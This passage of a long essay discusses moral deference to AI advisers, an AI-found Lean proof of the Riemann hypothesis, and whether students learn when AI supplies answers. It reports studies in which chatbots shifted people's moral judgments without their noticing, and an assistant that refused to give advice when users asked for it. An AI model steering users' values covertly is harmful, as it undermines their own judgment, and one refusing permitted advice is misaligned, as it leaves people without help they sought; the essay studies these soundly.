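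If Dishaw is right, deferring on a moral verdict may do less damage than Hills fears. When Anna accepts her friend's answer, she corrects a mistake about the balance of reasons and still understands the reasons themselves, including what is at stake for her family. But an app that explained every verdict perfectly might not help the hedge fund manager, who already has the explanation. This supports Howell's view that something besides explanatory understanding matters, although Dishaw considers it a kind of understanding and Howell considers it a matter of character.

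### Where the two sides still differ

Few people on either side now think moral deference is always wrong or always harmless. Hills says it is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable, and that some people would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told. Sliwa grants that a perfect moral agent would never need to ask. Fileva proposes that moral deference needs a justification, which it often has, while letting someone else do your non-moral reasoning usually needs none.

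Enoch's claim that everyone agrees there is something fishy about moral deference is no longer quite true, if it ever was. Gopal Sreenivasan's *A plea for moral deference* rejects that consensus, and Lillehammer's *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy* (2014) argues that moral testimony poses no distinctive puzzle. Sliwa's position is close to theirs, since she thinks that whatever is wrong in the troubling cases can also go wrong in non-moral ones. Hills, Howell, Knutzen and Fileva all think that morality requires something more of people, but they disagree about whether it is understanding, an integrated character or taking part in a shared practice.

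The most important practical disagreement is over how much people may put others at risk in order to think for themselves. Enoch's argument gets stronger as the adviser becomes more reliable than the person being advised, while the benefits Knutzen describes stay about the same. If an adviser were far more reliable than any human, deferring would therefore be the better choice on many more questions.

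Enoch's duty is mainly about what people do, while Hills's argument is mainly about what they should come to understand, and people can act on an answer before they have finished thinking about it. If Eleanor has good reason to trust her friend, she can stop eating meat today and spend the next few months working out why it is wrong. Taking that time does the animals no harm. Her first meatless meals may have less moral worth than if she had already seen the reasons, but waiting until she understood them would have meant continuing to eat meat, or at least risking it.

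## Moral advice from AI systems

If the case for deferring gets stronger as the adviser gets better, it matters how good AI systems are at giving moral advice. Several teams have asked people to rate it. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They thought GPT-4o's advice was more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and saw no clear difference in nuance. In a separate experiment, people slightly preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants.

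The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that people who read quickly may not appreciate an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the columns during training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this training problem by testing the older GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. To address the concern about quick readers, they asked 69 business students and a panel of 18 academics and clergy, as well as 100 people online. None of them knew who had written each answer. When participants rated the usefulness of single answers, GPT-4 and Appiah scored about the same. When they chose between two answers, they picked GPT-4's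 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the result suggests only that they did not find GPT-4's advice obviously worse.

Style may explain part of these results. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing who wrote them. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's high ratings to its writing style. Meincke and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate.

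People's attitudes to the source also affect which advice they prefer. In a further experiment by Meincke and colleagues with 642 people, 72.6% of those who had to choose an adviser before seeing any advice chose a human. Among those who read both answers, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were named and 46.3% did when they were not.

Both models are old, and newer ones would probably do at least as well. But people can find advice thoughtful even when it is wrong, and these raters did not have to show that they understood it.

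### Whether the advice changes people's minds

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel and colleagues, 2023) states its main finding in its title. Later experiments have examined whether such changes in judgment last. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from overall outcomes, and measured how far people leaned toward each approach.

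The researchers used 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the act does more good than harm, and in the other ten it does not. Suppose a person rejects a share *a* of the first ten acts and a share *b* of the second ten. Their score for outcomes, U = *b* − *a*, measures how much the outcome changes their answers. Their score for rules, D = *a* / (1 − U), measures how often they reject harm when the outcome doesn't decide their answer. Someone who rejects six of the first ten and nine of the second ten gets U = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and D = 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86.

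In the first experiment, 124 people responded to a set of dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before answering again. Those who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on rules, and the others scored higher on outcomes. When they answered alone again two weeks later, both changes remained, although the shift towards rules had weakened. The dilemmas were the same each time, so some people may have remembered their answers.

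In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that five-minute conversations with a chatbot had lasting effects on people's moral judgments. The 53 participants rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Neither had moved back two weeks later. Ratings stayed the same when people had only chatted about topics such as cats and dogs.

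Extreme ratings often drift towards the middle when people answer a second time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so this drift could have explained the shift in ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, because they rated the persuasive chatbot as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. This is weak evidence, since a person can know that a chatbot is arguing with them and still give it an average score.

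People should change their minds when they hear a good argument, so a change is not a bad sign in itself. But the person's rating, not the case, determined which way this chatbot argued, so any improvement in the person's judgment was luck.

### One dilemma and three kinds of system

Suppose Ruth discovers that her friend Colin, the treasurer of a local food bank, has claimed £3,000 for expenses he never had. He was behind on his rent. He promises to pay it back by the summer and begs her not to tell the trustees.

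She could ask a system that gives only verdicts. The best-known example is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. A user types in a short description of an act, and Delphi returns a phrase such as "it's rude". *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) recounts that users began posting its answers on social media almost immediately. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgements, mostly by educated white Americans (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). On new examples it matched such judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4.

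That figure measures agreement with a group of people, not moral accuracy. Delphi classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) published a rebuttal of the project, *A word on machine ethics*. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue more generally in *Beyond Verdicts* that matching human verdicts may be a poor test of the reasoning a moral adviser needs.

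Even if the verdicts were always right, Ruth would learn only that she should report Colin. She would be in the same position as Gary with his infallible moral app, unless she asked more questions. Delphi's verdicts change with the details: killing a bear is wrong, killing it to save a child is okay, and killing it to please a child is wrong. Ruth could add that Colin has promised to repay the money, or that she would give him two days to confess first. If only the second detail changed the verdict, she would learn something about which considerations count. She might then work out why, but she would have to do so herself, and nothing would confirm that she had found the right reason.

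An ordinary chatbot gives reasons with its verdict. If Ruth told it the whole story, it might advise her to give Colin two days to tell the trustees himself before she tells them. It might explain that the money was for people who can't afford food, and that the trustees can't protect the rest of it unless they know what happened. Waiting for Colin to repay the money would leave the decision to the man who took it, while warning him first would let Ruth treat him as a friend without helping him hide anything. If Ruth already cares about the people who use the food bank but hadn't connected them with Colin's expenses, this explanation could give her real understanding, but otherwise she may only be able to repeat it.

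She can also argue back, for example by saying that Colin might lose his home. What she learns depends on how the system responds. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models responded to challenges on subjects such as health and law, though not ethics. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, but the share that dropped it ranged from 0.8% for one model to 40% for another. If Ruth's adviser drops its claim whenever she objects, she can't tell whether her objection was any good. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that four models' verdicts often changed when the same conflict was described from a different point of view, so Colin might get a different answer than Ruth would. An oracle would presumably not have these faults.

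Many people seem to want reasons based on what they care about, even when they don't like the conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire about values to build three advisers for each of 121 people. When participants chose which one to ask about everyday dilemmas, their most common choice, at 40%, was the adviser that argued from their own values against the decision the questionnaire predicted they would make. But that prediction could be wrong, so some of them may already have agreed with the adviser.

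Ruth's third option is a system that asks questions and leaves the verdict to her. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes one after considering systems that people would simply obey and systems that apply values the user has chosen. With the second kind, Ruth might rank loyalty first and be advised to keep quiet, without ever asking whether loyalty requires it. Lara and Deckers object that if the machine stopped working, she would decide no better than before. Some of their other objections, such as the risk of machine error, matter less for an oracle, but the loss of practice matters just as much.

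With their assistant, Ruth has to give her own answer first. Say that she plans to keep quiet, because friends don't inform on each other and Colin will repay the money. The assistant has six functions, and each could lead to a question:

- **Facts:** what makes her think that Colin can repay it?
- **Concepts:** does loyalty to a friend include hiding what he has done?
- **Logic:** if she would report a stranger for this, why not Colin?
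- **Ethical plausibility:** does she know that most people would expect the trustees to hear about it?
- **Her own condition:** is tonight a good time to decide, when she has hardly slept?
- **Carrying out the decision:** how will she raise it with Colin?

Some of these questions also give information. One of Lara and Deckers's examples is "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?", from which the user learns that the assertion has no scientific basis. So Ruth would still take facts, and perhaps some logic, on trust, but not the moral verdict.

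The table shows what she would probably have at the end, assuming that the first two systems give the right verdict.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer to act on | Yes | Yes | Only if she reaches it herself |
| The reason it is right | Only what she can guess | Yes, though perhaps only on trust | As much as she works out |
| Something to say to Colin | Very little | The system's reasons | Her own reasons |
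| Practice at judging | Little, unless she tries variations | Some, if she argues back | The most |

### Objections to asking only questions

Questions take time, and the trustees may be meeting tonight. Some assistants of this kind also refuse to give answers. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) describes one for personal decisions that told users it couldn't give opinions or advice when they asked for them. An oracle that did this would let Ruth make a mistake it could have prevented.

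Ruth might well make a mistake. She could answer every question, clear up every contradiction and still decide to protect Colin. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), AI teammates in moral discussions enriched the structure of people's justifications but did not necessarily change their direction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people in Ruth's position decide correctly 70% of the time alone, 85% of the time when a system asks them good questions and 99% of the time if they follow an oracle. Over 100 decisions, people using the questioning system would then make 14 more mistakes than people following the oracle.

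Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that moral enhancement should aim to improve a person's capacity to decide reflectively, not to influence behaviour directly. That is a good aim for Ruth, but if she gets this wrong, the food bank's users go without, so Enoch's argument about imposing risks on others applies fully here.

Questions can also steer people. "Whose dinner did that money pay for?" and "What will happen to Colin's children?" are both fair questions, and Ruth's decision may depend on which one she thinks about longer. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues used ended every reply with an open question, and people still moved in the direction it was pushing. Lara and Deckers want an assistant with no built-in values, but somebody has to decide which of Ruth's assumptions it should question. They also expect it to persuade people better than human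 advisers do, which would make a slanted one more dangerous. If a system tells Ruth to report Colin, she knows what it is recommending and can ask why, but she may not notice which way a series of questions is steering her.

*AI Moral Enhancement* proposes several AI questioners, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. Any one of them would find it harder to steer Ruth, but the process would take even longer. A simpler remedy is to combine the designs. The system could ask for Ruth's view, question it, and then give its own verdict and reasons. If the trustees are meeting tonight, it could give the verdict first and leave the questions for the weekend.

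### Judging the next case alone

A year later, Ruth finds out that a colleague has been signing in for another, who leaves early to look after her father. Someone is again deceiving people who trusted them, but the employer loses little and might have agreed if anyone had asked. If Ruth understood why she should report Colin, she should be able to see which of those reasons apply here without asking an AI system.

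None of these studies compared the three designs on the same dilemmas, or tested people by giving them new cases some time later and examining their reasons as well as their verdicts. The second experiment by Lyu and colleagues came closest to such a test. In it, 274 Americans answered the 20 dilemmas, either alone or after talking to one of the two chatbots, and then answered questions about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed.

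The outcome-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards outcomes, but this had no clear effect on their views of the policies. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards rules, and the researchers estimate that this made them less willing to vote for any of the 11 policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty and broader methods of interrogating terrorists. Someone who understood the relevant moral rules would probably distinguish between these policies. For example, a rule against cruelty counts against harsh interrogation, but a rule about respecting people's choices about their own bodies supports abortion rights. Lyu and colleagues explain the pattern as a preference for leaving things as they are over taking an action that might be wrong. People could pick up that preference from a chatbot without being able to say what is wrong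 with any of the policies.

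## Mathematics when the proof comes from a machine

Unlike an AI system's verdict on Ruth's friend, its answer to a mathematical question can come with a proof, and a computer can check every step. People can then be sure the answer is true without trusting the system that found it, but still have no idea why it is true.

Yehuda Rav, a mathematician and philosopher, considered a more extreme case in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999). He imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA, named after Pythagoras and the Pythia, the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. A mathematician types in any mathematical statement, and the machine answers "true" or "false". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do this, so Rav asked his readers to pretend that one could. He thought the machine would be a disaster for mathematics because people would stop looking for proofs, which contain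 most of what mathematicians know.

One of Rav's examples is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is the sum of 5 and 23. PYTHIAGORA would settle it at once, but mathematicians who tried to prove it had to invent new methods. Around 1920 Viggo Brun developed a kind of sieve, a way to estimate how many numbers are left after crossing out the multiples of small primes, and others have since used sieves on many unrelated questions. If Brun could have asked PYTHIAGORA, he would have got a one-word answer and might never have built the sieve. Rav compared proofs to the roads of a transport network and theorems to the bus stops along them.

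The argument is strong on what proofs contain but weaker on what people would do. Mathematicians spend years trying to prove statements they firmly believe, so a reliable answer of "true" wouldn't obviously stop them. They could also get proofs out of PYTHIAGORA. Whether a statement has a formal proof of under a million symbols is a mathematical question, and so is whether some such proof begins with a bracket. With 64 possible symbols, six yes-or-no questions are enough to identify each one, so a patient user could write out a whole proof that is correct, though it might be unreadable.

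Mathematicians had already faced a milder form of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and had a computer check them. William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over this proof reflected people's desire to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought mathematicians make progress by helping people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, and that proving theorems is only one way to do that.

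Thurston had learned this from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a string of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He came to think his papers had given them results without the way of thinking behind them, and that many people assumed he would soon prove whatever was left. When he later worked on three-dimensional shapes, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought, and many people joined in. So a very productive solver, even a human one, can leave a field with more theorems but fewer people who understand it.

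### A proof that nobody had read

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any given number. Below a million, it predicts about 78,628, which is about 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, and that at a million it is below about 550. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then".

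All of those results now hold outright. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized version of it, which he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He released it as a formal proof, written in the language Lean so that a computer can check it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. That is seven times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and only one file contained comments for human readers, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

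Several people began checking the proof immediately. Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted most of his results the same day, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He compiled all the files and confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He then ran every file through Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each step of a proof. He also used independently written kernels, in case Lean's had a bug. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* reports that the two organizations that maintain Lean and Mathlib said the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

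The one job left for people was to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, since a kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but can't check the statement's meaning. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state the theorems and removes one clause at a time to see what changes. In two of the lines about the generalized version, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" would make the statement false. Someone therefore had to read the twenty-odd lines carefully, though not the other 17 million.

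By 21 November mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge was partly in the same position. TechSpot reports that he was still working to understand the mathematics in his own proof.

In his announcement, he also said that he had produced a version in ordinary language that ran to more than 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated this. On 23 November he said that the figure was a joke and apologized. As Adrien (2026) points out in *Hypothèse de Riemann*, the joke concerned only the written version and did not affect whether the proof was valid. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages but gives no source, so this number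 may also be unreliable. Either version would be far too long for anyone to learn from.

### How the argument works

The proof has two parts, and people understand one of them much better than the other.

Riemann found that the error in the formula for counting primes up to x is a sum of waves, one for each of the important "zeros" of a function called zeta. Each zero has a number β between 0 and 1, and its wave grows roughly like x^β. The Riemann hypothesis says that β is always exactly ½. The zeros come in mirror pairs, so if one had a β of 0.4, another would have a β of 0.6 and would cause a much larger error. When x is 10²⁰, for example, x^0.6 is a hundred times x^0.5.

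Bartosz Naskręcki mapped the proof in an online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). According to the atlas, the proof establishes that certain weighted sums over primes stay below an upper bound only slightly higher than √x. The bound holds on long stretches of numbers, which occur arbitrarily far out. A zero with a β of 0.6 would produce a wave that eventually exceeded the bound in one of those stretches. The proof gives no matching lower bound, but none is needed because a wave that falls must also rise. So no zero has a β above ½, and because zeros come in mirror pairs, none has a β below ½ either.

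The hard part is to show that the ceiling exists. Alpöge took the idea from Sergei Stepanov's new proof of a related theorem about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov used a polynomial to limit how many points there can be. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros. If it has a triple zero at every point being counted, each point counts as three of the 12 zeros, so there can be at most four points. A polynomial of the same degree with more repeated zeros at each point would give a lower ceiling.

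A triple zero is a place where a polynomial and its first two derivatives vanish. Triple zeros are hard to imitate with ordinary primes because nobody has a straightforward way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof instead uses theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in a chain adds something like one more repetition of the zero. For a sum over primes up to x, the chain has about √x lifts, or a thousand when x is a million. Alpöge had been looking for a way to carry Stepanov's method over, and Claude suggested the length of the chain.

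Someone who knows only this much can answer some new questions, such as why a zero at 0.51 would also cause trouble, though perhaps only for enormous numbers, and why a longer chain of lifts would give a lower ceiling. But they can't explain why a theta lift should behave like a repeated zero, so they would have to take that on trust.

### The attempts to explain it

The first obstacle was the length of the code, which volunteers tried to shrink by automatically deleting everything that the final theorems did not use. Jay reports that this removed only about 8% of it, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Their analysis still showed that the final argument takes up just 6.6% of the code. The rest consists of the tools for that argument, including much established theory that nobody had put into Lean before.

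On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a complete rewrite in two editions. One has about 76,000 lines and aims to be as short as possible. The other has about 300,000 lines and aims to be readable, with notes and a guide. Rubinstein checked the shorter edition and found that it proves exactly the same five theorems as the original.

At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one person would need about 16 years to read the original, but 104 days for the readable edition. Someone could now go through the whole proof alone. But like Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, they might accept every step without seeing how the conclusion follows, and in 300,000 lines of code they would have many chances to lose track of the argument.

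Other people tried to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had a 164-page draft the day after the announcement and a 265-page draft a day later. He wrote both with the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. The longer draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which sets the ceiling, and two further estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems. For the main inequality, it offers thirteen hypotheses that imply it but doesn't fully prove any of them. Rubinstein acknowledges this and calls the draft a work in progress. The Lean code already proves the inequality, so the theorem is not in doubt, but the draft doesn't yet explain why the inequality is true.

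In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Olga Holtz (2026) gives a shorter route for the easier part. She shows that it is enough to bound a certain sum over primes from one side, on average, at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, rather than at every point of a long stretch. These sparse samples are still enough to detect any zero on the wrong side of the line. Such an improvement helps people understand a proof because it shows how little the hard part has to establish. But Holtz stresses that the paper does not derive the bound that comes from the hard part.

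McBurnett describes two more accounts. Rubinstein followed his draft with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page version that lists the steps it assumes. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians packed a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist talk about the proof. The crowd is good evidence that mathematicians wanted to know more than they had learned from the Lean code.

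The table compares the main written accounts.

| Account | What a reader can follow | What a reader still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sernau's readable edition | Every step, in code with a guide | Nothing, given enough time |
| Naskręcki's atlas | The plan, and why the ceiling is enough | Much of the arithmetic behind the ceiling |
| Rubinstein's 265 pages | How the hypothesis follows from the main inequality | Thirteen hypotheses behind that inequality |
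| Holtz's paper | A shorter route from a weaker bound | The arithmetic behind that bound |
| Adriazola's 73 pages | A readable version of the argument | The steps he lists |

Two weeks after the announcement, a specialist in primes could understand why the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis, but may not have seen why there is a ceiling. This is still real understanding, like that of the person who reasoned from the odd-number formula without knowing why it holds. Experts in theta lifts and related subjects probably understand some of the steps that establish the ceiling. But every account written for human readers leaves them to take some of the proof on trust, and nobody has yet shown publicly that they understand all of it.

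We cannot conclude much from a two-week delay. After Andrew Wiles first announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it took over a year to produce a correct version, and many mathematicians took longer than that to learn it. The four-colour theorem is a more worrying comparison. Twenty years after Appel and Haken's proof, another team had cut the number of arrangements to 633, but they still needed a computer to check them. A proof that consists of hundreds of separate cases may have no shorter explanation. The Riemann proof looks more promising, because Sernau's team removed over 99% of the code in five days, and people can describe the plan of what remains.

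### An AI proof that experts could follow

A result from the previous month went much better. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It says that β, the real part of a zero of the zeta function, never exceeds some fixed number below 1, say 0.99. Before this, nobody could rule out zeros with β as close to 1 as you like. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most of the consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this weaker one.

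Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked the proof and found no new concepts in it. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of those ideas came from earlier work by Dunn and Radziwiłł, who were among those now studying the proof.

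Like Boyd's baseball fan, the experts already had most of the necessary background, but nobody seems as well prepared for the full proof. Its hard part draws on theta lifts, the symmetries of equations and several other subjects, and few people know all of them. Alpöge has said that he has little mastery of some of this material, although he had been preparing to work on the problem since he was a student.

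Background may not be the whole explanation, because the full proof was also much longer and came out only as code. But people who had spent years on the subject could learn from the quasi-Riemann proof within days, which counts against the idea that machine proofs are unintelligible by nature. TechSpot reports that Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, called that proof the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years. He predicted that humans and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050, and Alpöge and Claude proved it about a month later.

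### Whether an unintelligible proof is a proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think mathematicians should ask for more than formal correctness. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof has traditionally been something mathematicians can grasp and share. They think proof is special because it gives people reasons that don't rest on anyone's word. Mathematicians may trust a colleague's theorem in practice, but they can in principle check the proof themselves.

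De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. The usual explanation for why people can still rely on them is that someone *could* turn them into formal proofs. They suggest that the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

They are right that something changed on 20 November. An engineer who relies on a theorem she has never checked normally assumes that some mathematician understands it, but nobody had that understanding of the Riemann hypothesis. In John Greco's terms, Claude had brought something new into the community, and no expert could pass on an understanding of it.

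It still seems clearer to call the Lean code a proof and to say that mathematicians want an explanation as well. On the day Alpöge announced his result, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page claimed proof of the same hypothesis, written entirely by a human. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found that 293 of its statements were false as printed. They also found that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove, because it depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Masullo's text did not prove the theorem, even though it was in ordinary mathematical language that people could read and discuss, whereas Alpöge's unreadable code did prove it.

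De Toffoli and Duede go further in the introduction to their article, saying that none of the AI proofs have given people insight. The quasi-Riemann proof is a counterexample. Mathematicians have learned even from the Riemann proof that Stepanov's method can work for ordinary primes, which is worth knowing even before they understand how.

### From the first proof to the right one

Tao accepts machine proofs and asks what should happen to them next. In the summer of 2026, he told the International Congress of Mathematicians that mathematics was moving from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance of them. McBurnett reports that Tao wants the profession to give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs, which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing them. In the last stage, which he calls canonicalization, a result is "given its right proof rather than its first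 proof". Tao considers this the most valuable part of the process.

For the rule about odd numbers, the first proof might be pages of algebra, and the right one would be the drawing with L-shapes. The work on the Riemann hypothesis went through the same stages very quickly. Alpöge's 17 million lines were the first proof, Sernau and Rubinstein began to digest it in a rewrite and a set of drafts, and Holtz's use of fourth powers is a step towards the right one.

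Tao also warns that polish can remove useful friction. A reader who gets stuck on a badly explained step has to work out what is missing, and may learn more that way than from a smooth explanation. Smooth writing may also leave readers thinking they understand when they don't. Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses are useful friction because they mark exactly where the explanation stops. An AI system could easily write an account in which the same gaps were hard to notice.

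Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, is more concerned with how mathematicians decide what matters. In *Some Thoughts on Automation and Mathematical Research* (2024), he imagined a machine that teaches itself advanced mathematics and is then available to every mathematician. He expected it to change what mathematicians value, because their sense of a result's importance depends partly on how hard it is to prove. If a machine can prove nearly anything, difficulty becomes a much weaker guide to importance. Mathematicians would then have to decide more deliberately, without help from a kernel, which questions are worth asking and which answers are worth understanding.

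This partly answers Rav, who feared that mathematicians with PYTHIAGORA would run out of ideas because nothing would force them to invent any. Venkatesh's machine would also relieve them of the need to prove things, but they would still have to choose what to think about. It is difficult to predict whether they would choose well without the discipline of hard problems. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that some would leave the field.

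The mathematician Pavel Etingof and the historian Slava Gerovitch, both at MIT, are more hopeful. In their essay *Mathematics of the Future*, which McBurnett summarizes, they predict the end of an "ownership culture" where mathematicians compete to prove theorems first and gain lasting fame. They compare AI to strangers who bring a philosopher's stone to a city that uses gold as money. Once anyone can make gold, nobody has much reason to fight over it. They would like mathematicians to earn recognition for deep understanding, judgement and communication, and they tell young mathematicians that there is no race with AI to win. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July 2026, but notes that his views predate this work.

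Etingof and Gerovitch also expect AI to do much of the explaining. They imagine AI agents that distil a vast library of machine-made mathematics into a form people can use, with mathematicians as its interpreters. The first drafts on the Riemann hypothesis give this some support, since AI systems helped to produce a 164-page account in a day. Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. For example, according to Alpöge, the first theorem in Claude's own enormous written version began with the observation that a number other than one half must be either more or less than one half.

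Better explanations will probably come, and they may well come from AI. How much they help will depend on the reader. A good fifty-page account might be enough for the few people who already know both the study of primes and the theory of theta lifts. A graduate student would need to learn a great deal first, though an AI system could teach much of that too. Most other people will never learn why the ceiling exists, just as few of them ever learned why Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but they can still understand the waves.

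Rav's worry was about methods, and a method is only useful to someone who can apply it to a new problem. McBurnett notes that within ten days of Alpöge's announcement, the AI company Axiom extended the method to the corresponding hypothesis for families of other number systems, assuming that three published theorems are correct. So the proof did contain a method that others could use, as Rav said proofs do. It is less clear how much of the method the people at Axiom understood and how much they left to their software. If mathematicians can soon use chained theta lifts on problems of their own choosing, without asking an AI system how to do each step, they will have the kind of understanding that Alison Hills describes.

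## What people learn when AI gives them the answer

Mathematicians study a machine's proof to understand it, but people who ask an AI system an everyday question often just want the answer, for instance to finish their homework. To find out what they learn, researchers let some people use AI for a task, have others do it alone, and then test everyone without AI. The AI users often do worse on the test, though not always. Their results seem to depend heavily on whether they asked for the answer or for help working it out.

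### Practising with the answers at hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which involved nearly a thousand mathematics students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised on a set of problems and took a closed-book exam. The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program running on OpenAI's GPT-4 that would usually solve a problem if a student asked. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the full solution.

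Students with only their books scored 28% on the practice problems and 32% on the exam. Those with GPT Base scored about 42% in practice but 27% on the exam, 17% lower than the students with only books. Those with GPT Tutor scored about 64% in practice and 32% on the exam. The tutor's hints prevented the loss, but its students learned no more than those with only books, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice.

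An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives evidence that GPT Base did not simply mislead people, even though it was right only 51% of the time. Most users just asked it for the answer. When it tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, its users did not do clearly worse on the matching exam problem, which suggests that they had not absorbed its reasoning.

An oracle would not make GPT Base's mistakes, but the researchers' figures imply that even for a problem GPT Base always got right, exam scores would be 3.5 points lower than without AI. This estimate is so imprecise that there may be no loss.

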